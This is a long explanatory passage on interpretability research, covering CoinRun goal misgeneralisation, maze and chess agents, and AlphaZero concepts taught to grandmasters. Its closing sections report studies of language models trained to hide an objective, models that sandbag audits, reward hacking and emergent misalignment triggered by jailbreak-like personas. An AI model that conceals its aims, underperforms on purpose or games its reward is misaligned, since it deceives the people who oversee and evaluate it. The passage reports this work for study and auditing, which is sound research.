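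| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Both in view | Only the coin in view | Only the wall in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three networks would give the same estimates at the end of an ordinary level. To tell them apart by their estimates, someone would have to separate the coin from the wall.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

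A more direct way to check what a feature does is to remove it. If v is the feature's direction, Hilton's team edited the weights of the next layer so that, instead of the activations a at each position, it effectively received

a − (a·v / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They made one version of the network without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. As a comparison, they also ran the original network with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the share of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

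| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. This is good evidence that the label was right and that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit was also fairly specific, though it caused some extra collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

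However, the edited agent still avoided many more buzzsaws than an agent that couldn't see them. The edit raised the failure rate by 12.4 percentage points, while making buzzsaws invisible raised it by 31.8, so the edit removed only about 39% of the benefit of seeing them. Repeating the procedure increased this share to about 50% at most before it began to damage other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the feature's top examples did not show.

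Both edits removed features that detect dangers. Removing the coin feature in the same way, or making the coin invisible, might have shown that the agent could still finish ordinary levels without detecting the coin.

### Training on fewer levels

Hilton's team also found that the features became harder to interpret when they trained the agent on fewer levels. They trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. They looked at whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value function made sense. These are the averages:

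| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each one, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

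Hilton's team proposed a "diversity hypothesis" to explain this. It holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun rearranges platforms, enemies and buzzsaws in every game level, so the network needs a general way to recognise them. But the game has only a few images for these objects, and the network's earliest layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours.

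The evidence is suggestive at best, and the researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgments were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 53% of the features interpretable and the other only 9%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear.

The levels also lacked diversity in the position of the coin, which this experiment kept at the right-hand end even with 100,000 levels.

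### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agents on 100,000 ordinary levels of a newer version of CoinRun, then moved the coin from the end of the level to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

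The researchers later called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. It happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The researchers use "goal" to mean a description that helps to predict what the agent does, without assuming that the network explicitly represents it. "Get to the end of the level" predicts this agent's behaviour on the new levels much better than "get the coin". Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned the first goal because it is simpler to carry out, since the agent mostly just has to keep moving right.

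In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post on the same research, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) report that the network published by Hilton's team behaves the same way. The agent with the coin feature therefore also runs past the coin, unless it happens to bump into it.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental. In one level, the agent jumped up and down at the right-hand end forever, although the coin was to its left. The researchers also let an agent continue learning on the new levels without any information about rewards. This agent went back for the coin in that level, but it still got the coin in only 65% of levels overall.

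### The policy and the value function had different goals

"Get to the end of the level" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To find out which, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. Their agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" describes the policy better.

But the value function was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and it fell once the agent had passed through. An agent that sought the highest value would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. In an actor-critic network like this one, the value function helps to train the policy but isn't used to choose actions, so in unfamiliar situations the policy can choose actions that lead to states with lower values.

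Koch and colleagues also tested how much the coin affected the value function. They compared the function's average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the coin made no discernible difference. In maps of which pixels most affected the estimate, the wall seemed more important than the coin. But the maps sometimes highlighted the coin too, so they couldn't on their own rule out that it had some effect.

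This limits what the contributions Hilton's team calculated could show about the agent's goal. Even if the coin feature raises the value estimate, it may not affect which way the agent runs.

### Looking for the coin feature again

jbkjr and Langosco repeated the feature analysis with images from the altered levels. This time no feature clearly detected coins. The top examples of several features contained many coins, but some of them also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. The coin also generally stopped making a positive contribution to the value function. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the coin in some way that depends on its surroundings, but that it isn't clear how. As with the BERT neuron, what a feature seemed to mean depended on the dataset.

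Hilton replied in the comments under the post. He agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several doubts about the new feature analysis. The altered levels came from the newer version of the game, which doesn't show the speed squares that were present throughout his team's training of the network, so the images differed more from the training images than Koch and colleagues had realised. The missing squares could have affected the coin feature in particular, since it had responded strongly to one of them.

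jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their contributions. The original coin feature might still have been there, but with too weak an effect for the program to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones. This could also help to show whether the coin feature had become less active or whether later layers had stopped using it.

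His last point applies to top-activating examples in general. An object can appear in most of a feature's top examples even if the feature gives it little weight. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 for a platform plus 1 for a buzzsaw:

| What the patch shows | Activation |
|---|---|
| Platform and buzzsaw | 6 |
| Platform only | 5 |
| Buzzsaw only | 1 |

If the dataset contains enough patches with both a buzzsaw and a platform, they will fill the whole list of top examples. A reader may then call this a buzzsaw feature, although it hardly responds to a buzzsaw without a platform. Hilton thought something like this had happened with one of his team's features, labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All its top examples contain buzzsaws, but it is often active on platforms without any. Similarly, coins could appear throughout a feature's top examples without being the main thing it detects.

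### What clips of ordinary levels could have shown

Clips of the agent playing ordinary levels probably wouldn't have revealed its goal either. None of these researchers tested policy summaries of CoinRun, but these levels are built so that an agent that pursues the coin and one that only moves right would both run to the end, avoid the same dangers and touch the coin. A better rule for selecting clips couldn't help, because no clip from ordinary levels would show the two agents behaving differently.

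Koch and colleagues connect this to a known problem in inferring goals from behaviour. If two goals lead to the same best actions in every situation the agent meets, even a viewer who reasoned perfectly about goals could not tell them apart by watching the agent, and would have to guess. Most people would probably guess that the agent's goal is to reach the coin, because that is the point of the game.

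Clips from the altered levels would be much more informative, but the choice of clips would matter a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result, and its website shows videos, described there as "cherry-picked", of the agent going to the end of the level. They prove that the agent can ignore a coin, but not that it usually does. With the agent from the 2023 experiment, someone could just as easily have chosen five clips in which it picked up the moved coin, since this happened in more than half of the levels. Those five clips together would be less informative than a single clip of the agent jumping at the far end with the coin behind it.

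The top-activating examples suggested that the network could detect coins, which was at least partly true on ordinary levels. They couldn't show that the coin influenced where the agent went. A network can represent an object for many reasons even if the agent doesn't pursue it. For example, the coin in ordinary levels reliably indicates that the level is about to end, which is useful for estimating the chance of success.

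Hilton's edits removed the buzzsaw feature and changed how often the agent hit buzzsaws, which provided the kind of evidence that had been missing. The evidence for the coin came from changing the game.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns this kind of test into a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent keeps heading for the end of the level when the coin is guaranteed, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get it, because it no longer travels to the end of the level if someone puts the coin right in front of it.

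### Training that separates the coin from the wall

Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ignored it in the test. A commenter on the forum post noted that moving it in just 2% of levels cut this failure to about a third, although the agents died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* also found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

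This works if the designers already know what to vary. In a more complex environment, they may not notice that two things almost always occur together in training. If the coin were moved in only one level in 10,000, an agent that ignored it would lose at most 0.01% of its average reward, so ordinary training would do little to change its behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that gives more weight to such levels. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. The method trains the agent to minimise its highest regret in any level (minimax regret) rather than to maximise its average reward. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret in that level, however rare such levels are. The paper proves that, in its formal model, goal misgeneralisation can occur with approximate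 training for average reward but not for minimax regret. In experiments on grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on ordinary random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

Language models can fail in much the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every training question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

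### A network trained to recognise success

An agent can do well in CoinRun without paying attention to the coin, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its network represents the coin poorly. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks that predicted reward instead of playing the game, so the coin should have mattered more to them. Their input was two consecutive frames, and the reward for that step was 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

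After training on a million steps of play with accurate rewards, the networks were accurate on ordinary levels. Filan then edited 16 pairs of frames in which the agent reached the coin. When he moved both the agent and the coin to the left, the average prediction fell from 9.7 to 6.0 for one network and to 7.6 for another. When he put the coin above the agent, so that the agent jumped to reach it, the predictions fell to 0.15 and 0.3. The networks had failed to recognise success in an unfamiliar arrangement.

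Filan also looked inside the networks, with less success. Gradient ascent produced coloured patterns with an average predicted reward of about 700, 70 times the real maximum, but they revealed little about what the network was detecting. He then trained linear probes to read the distance between the agent and the coin from the networks' activations. Even when the coin was visible, the best probes only halved the error of always guessing the average distance. The edited frames had already shown that the networks couldn't be representing this distance and using it properly, because they would then have detected that the agent had reached the coin.

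The results from these networks suggest that accurate rewards and thousands of varied levels may not be enough for a network to learn the concept its designers intended. The results don't explain why the CoinRun agent runs right, because these networks aren't agents.

### A maze agent that researchers could redirect

Koch and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a related agent in more depth in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using both its behaviour and its internals. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

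Mini and colleagues first studied behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated. This agent had not simply learned to go to the corner. A prediction that it would always reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths separated, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by in a straight line, even allowing for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. A viewer shown only a few clips could have seen the agent pursue just the cheese or just the corner.

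To find features, the researchers moved the cheese around the same maze and looked for channels whose activity moved with it, rather than relying on top-activating examples. They found 11 such channels among the 128 in one layer. This is a stronger test than a list of patches with cheese in them, because the rest of the maze stays the same.

They then tested whether the agent used these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but other information in them also has some effect.

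Changing just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer was often enough to send the agent towards a different part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the typical probability that the agent would take each step on the direct path to the new target. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Hilton's team had found the same kind of gap when they compared removing the buzzsaw feature with hiding the buzzsaws.

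The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. The agent was still drawn to that corner, so knowing where it registers the cheese was not enough to control where it went.

A later project applied this approach to Heist, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys to reach a gem. In more complex levels, it has to take the blue key first. According to *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the agent goes for blue first about 93% of the time, but changing its activations can redirect it surprisingly easily.

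### A flaw visible inside a Pong network

Looking inside a network can sometimes reveal a mistaken strategy directly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a network that plays Pong using six numbers, which give the positions of the two paddles and the position and speed of the ball. The researchers penalised unnecessary connections during training and then removed the weakest ones. The resulting network had only 37 parameters and still won every game 21–0.

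The network had so few connections that the researchers could see a flaw others had already found in Pong agents. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position instead of the ball's. This shortcut works perfectly against that opponent, so ordinary games would give a viewer little reason to suspect it, just as ordinary CoinRun levels don't reveal the agent's indifference to the coin. The Pong network has only 37 parameters and six labelled inputs, so it can be read almost in full. But the CoinRun network has to recognise everything from pixels, and Hilton's team could interpret only one of its convolutional layers well.

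## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught through selected positions

The CoinRun researchers studied an agent's features and its behaviour separately. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied them together in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They used directions inside AlphaZero's network to choose chess positions, showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero played them, and tested whether the grandmasters then found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

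AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

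### Finding a concept vector

A direction v in the activations of one layer represents a concept. To find v, a program compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best with a lower-rated line from the same position. It ignores pairs with nearly equal ratings, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations for position t in the better line and z⁻ₜ those for position t in the worse line. The program solves this problem:

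minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t from 1 to T

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one at every step. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it.

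As written, a list of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version must also require some minimum gap. Here is a made-up example with three neurons, two steps and a minimum gap of 1:

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | −1, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 1, 3, −2 |

The solution is v = (0, ⅓, 0), which uses only the second neuron and gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps.

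One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 neurons, so a huge number of directions would fit a single pair of lines. They narrow the choice by also comparing the better line with worse lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on. But even a few hundred such conditions would leave many possible directions, so much depends on how they filter the results.

The researchers also looked where new concepts seemed likely, in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The difference between them is presumably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

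### Teaching another network first

For each concept vector, the program looks for prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same conditions. A position either passes or fails this test, whereas most top-activating examples are chosen by ranking. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), ranked positions for concepts that appear in a single position and took the top 2.5%, but those were known human concepts that the researchers used only to check the method.

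A position can pass by luck. If each of the ten steps were an independent coin flip, about one position in 1,000 would pass with a random direction. Successive positions in a line are very similar, so the real rate would be higher.

Schut and colleagues test whether a student model can learn from the prototypes. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that has learned to play chess but chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They train it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then test it on the others. For comparison, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removes 97.6% of the concepts.

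In the paper's examples, students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the concept's positions as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

However, the students that saw prototypes also did better on random positions, so they may have learned more about chess in general as well as the one concept. A student network is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It has the same design as its teacher, so it may pick up patterns that no human would notice.

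### Checking concepts against human games

The last filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

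They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would pass both filters.

This is a fairly weak test of whether an idea is new to people. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so those games should describe most of the vectors better than human games do. Grandmasters may also know ideas they rarely get to play.

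### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White must choose a ninth move. A grandmaster in the study moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, so White seems to have gained nothing.

But the advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved to h6.

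A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but they acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

### The study with four grandmasters

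The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each had three or four concepts, which differed between players. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A program had divided the puzzles randomly between the first and third phases. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting those from the first phase twice.

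An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the 2023 version, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This rule reduces the effect of lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
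| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(For the fourth player, the paper gives a gain of 6 points, which is the result if both scores are out of 16.)

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors from zero. That standard error seems too small. With eight increases, three ties and two decreases that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still statistically significant but much weaker evidence. This calculation also treats the 13 results as independent, although they came from only four players. If each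 player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept. Randomly dividing the puzzles kept the later ones from being systematically easier, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one batch could easily have been harder than the other. The study also had no control group that solved both batches without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

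### The concept or a general habit

Even if AlphaZero's solutions caused the improvement, the players may not have learned the concepts that the vectors encode. The solution to each of the two puzzles above is a quiet move. In a position for another concept, most players would continue an attack by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back so that it can start moving its pieces to the other side of the board. Someone who saw a dozen solutions like these might learn only to distrust the obvious move, which would help on the puzzles for every concept in the study.

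Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already routinely look for unusual ideas, so the examples are less likely to have changed their habits. That is reasonable, but the players missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so a change of habit could still have improved their scores a lot.

The design also made it hard to learn the concepts separately. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, so they had to work out which positions shared a concept.

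The main evidence for the concepts is that players improved on positions they hadn't seen. Their comments suggest that they understood many of AlphaZero's plans, but a player can understand each plan without seeing what connects it to the others. Schut and colleagues also related the concept vectors to known ideas. The concept with the bishop move, for example, is linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links help describe the vector but aren't evidence of what the player learned.

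A better test would have included new puzzles for concepts that the player hadn't studied. If scores had improved just as much on those, the improvement would probably have come from a general habit. The study could also have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, similar to the control it used for the student networks.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) included some of the missing controls in a study of much simpler chess lessons, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They taught online workers two basic tactics, forks and pins. All participants received recommended moves after their mistakes in practice. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, for example that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once.

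Nobody got help on the test puzzles. The group that had been given useful explanations did significantly better on them than the group given empty ones, but not significantly better than the group given none. The score combined speed and accuracy, and the analysis left out 44% of the test attempts, mostly because people hadn't finished them or had made too many mistakes. Satisfaction was about the same in all three groups, so the grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas ("clever", "very nice") is weak evidence that they learned from them.

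### How this differs from a policy summary

In the second phase, each grandmaster saw material much like a policy summary. The grandmaster then had to predict the agent's action in new situations, a test researchers have also proposed for policy summaries.

The AlphaZero work differs from HIGHLIGHTS mainly in how it selects examples. HIGHLIGHTS chooses states where the agent's Q-values are far apart, so its clips may have nothing in common except that the choice of action mattered. A direction inside the network links the AlphaZero positions. AlphaZero's estimates of how good different lines are also affect the selection, because they determine which lines the program compares.

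The positions also serve a different purpose. They come from cases where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so they show little about how it usually plays. A viewer could get quite the wrong idea from them about how often AlphaZero sacrifices its queen, for instance.

Schut and colleagues had an advantage over the policy summaries described earlier because they ran a learning test before the study. They could not have asked world champions, who have little time, to try thousands of concepts. Researchers could filter clips of other agents in a similar way by checking whether a simulated viewer predicts better after seeing them, as Lage and colleagues did with their models of how people generalise.

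### Near misses for chess explanations

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether an explanation of a chess move holds beyond the boards used to produce it. It also compares the continuations of a better and a worse move, this time using the chess engine Stockfish. A language model is given four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the worse one. It then writes a short program, called a motif, that should return "true" only for positions that follow the better move.

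The test uses 24 new positions. Eight follow the better move, eight follow the worse one, and eight are near misses, in which the player starts with the better move but later loses the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. In one case, for example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original boards but was also true of a near miss.

Most motifs failed. When Press and Golubev asked Claude Fable 5 for motifs, the average score was 3.1%. They then had it build a library of general motifs, test them on 200,000 positions, and choose from them for each move. The score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested, but a rule that answered at random for each position would average about 35%. Real motifs can do worse than random because a near miss often looks so much like a successful position that the motif gives the same answer for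 both.

Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the library in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference may be due to chance. Press and Golubev didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's play, and they don't claim that the motifs match the engine's internal reasoning. Near misses could still be useful for AlphaZero's prototypes, because they would show whether a player had learned when a quiet move works or only that such moves are often right.

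### Features in another chess network

Researchers have also looked for features in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) shows hand-picked features with boards from their 16 strongest activations. One feature seemed to be about protecting pieces and another about threats from rooks, but this analysis was only qualitative.

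Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further by testing such labels. They used tools related to SAEs that imitate the computation in each layer, and interpreted each feature from the squares where it was most active. They then wrote a rule for each of a selected set of features and checked it on up to 1,000 activations. These are some of the results, using precision and sensitivity as defined earlier:

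| Label | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

This kind of test is unusually easy in chess because a program can check exactly whether a queen threatens checkmate. Labels for tactics were much less reliable than the simple labels, which were excellent. Lin and colleagues think sensitivity is low for some features because the network makes finer distinctions than the rules do. Even so, the last feature in the table misses 90% of the threats it seems to detect.

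Three chess players also rated how consistent each feature's activations seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced the feature. The two kinds of learned feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

Lin and colleagues then changed features to see how the network's choice of move would change. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 91.7%. When they put the pawn back and instead switched off the feature that detects a white pawn there, it rose to 90.6%. Switching off the feature therefore had almost the same effect as removing the pawn, whereas removing the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun had much less effect than making the buzzsaws invisible.

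This is strong evidence that the network used the feature in that position. Lin and colleagues' explanation of why the pawn mattered is less certain. They argue that the network overvalued defence, partly because it detected a possible rook attack on g2. When they made the network treat another square as open to that attack, the probability of its preferred move, a pawn capture, fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

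## Language models with hidden or unwanted aims, examined from outside and inside

Researchers know what a chess program's aim is, but they may need to discover a language model's. They can look for it in the model's conversations and in its features. Two investigations in 2025 used both kinds of evidence, and several in 2026 compared them directly.

### An audit of a concealed objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and had four teams try to find it. The objective was to please reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. One, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to hide what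 it had learned.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success to inspecting SAE features, but adds that SAEs were only one of several techniques in the exercise. Another technique from the same research is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

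The audit shows that investigators can sometimes uncover an aim that a model has been trained to conceal, but it gives little evidence of how often they would succeed. If each team had the same independent chance of succeeding, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All the teams also examined the same model. When a team uses features alongside other evidence, its success doesn't show what it would have found without the features.

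Repeating the exercise with the same people wouldn't help, because they now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes this problem in a different audit, where a single team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. With one team and no repeats, the researchers couldn't estimate a detection rate. SAEs showed some promise, but only after the audit, when the investigators already knew which models were underperforming on purpose.

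*Diff Mining* later examined an open replication of the hidden-objective model. It compares the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and lists the tokens that stand out. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false claims. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 claims. But a person reading the list would still have to work out that "chocolate" had to do with recipes and reward models, and the claims that the tokens pointed to varied with the texts used.

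### Bad car advice and bank robbery

The other 2025 investigation looked for the cause of an obvious unwanted behaviour. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice didn't become misaligned.

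The answers showed that the model had become harmful in general. They didn't show what connected car maintenance with bank robbery.

To find out, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations before any of this fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and calculated the change for each feature i:

Δᵢ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

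They ranked the features by this change and took the top 1,000. They then steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations a at every token:

a + cd

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. The researchers limited c so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. The study focused on the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

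The features are numbered by rank, according to how much they changed after fine-tuning. The most effective feature was #10, and none of the nine ranked above it was among the final ten. A large change was therefore not enough to show that a feature mattered.

### What the top examples added

Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features mainly from their top-activating examples in two collections, one of web text and one of conversations with chatbots. These are the four most effective features:

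| Feature | Top examples in web text | Top examples in chats |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreaks, and passages that users called offensive |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Requests for sarcastic or opposite answers, and the replies |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Instructions to write sarcastically, and the resulting articles |
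| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts and role-played answers |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Someone who saw only the chats might have called #10 a jailbreak detector, and the web text alone might have suggested that it responded to cruel dialogue. Wang and colleagues concluded from both that it represents a type of character, which can be someone in a story or the role that a user wants the assistant to play in a jailbreak. This suggested an explanation for the bank robbery. Such a character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice could strengthen the whole character, including traits that have nothing to do with cars.

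The web text was more informative for the three sarcasm features because it separated advice, reported speech and fiction, whereas the chat examples for all three looked much the same.

The label "toxic persona" still took some interpretation. The web examples printed for #10 are a passage in which German airmen joke about firing at houses, a mock history of Texas that mentions enslaved prisoners of war, and a report on an award for sexist remarks. Only the first clearly fits the description in the table. The most active tokens often weren't the offensive ones.

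Wang and colleagues tested the label on 15,000 jailbreaks, which another language model sorted by whether they asked the assistant to adopt a rule-breaking persona. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. This test is much better evidence than a handful of top examples because it includes prompts that activated the feature only weakly.

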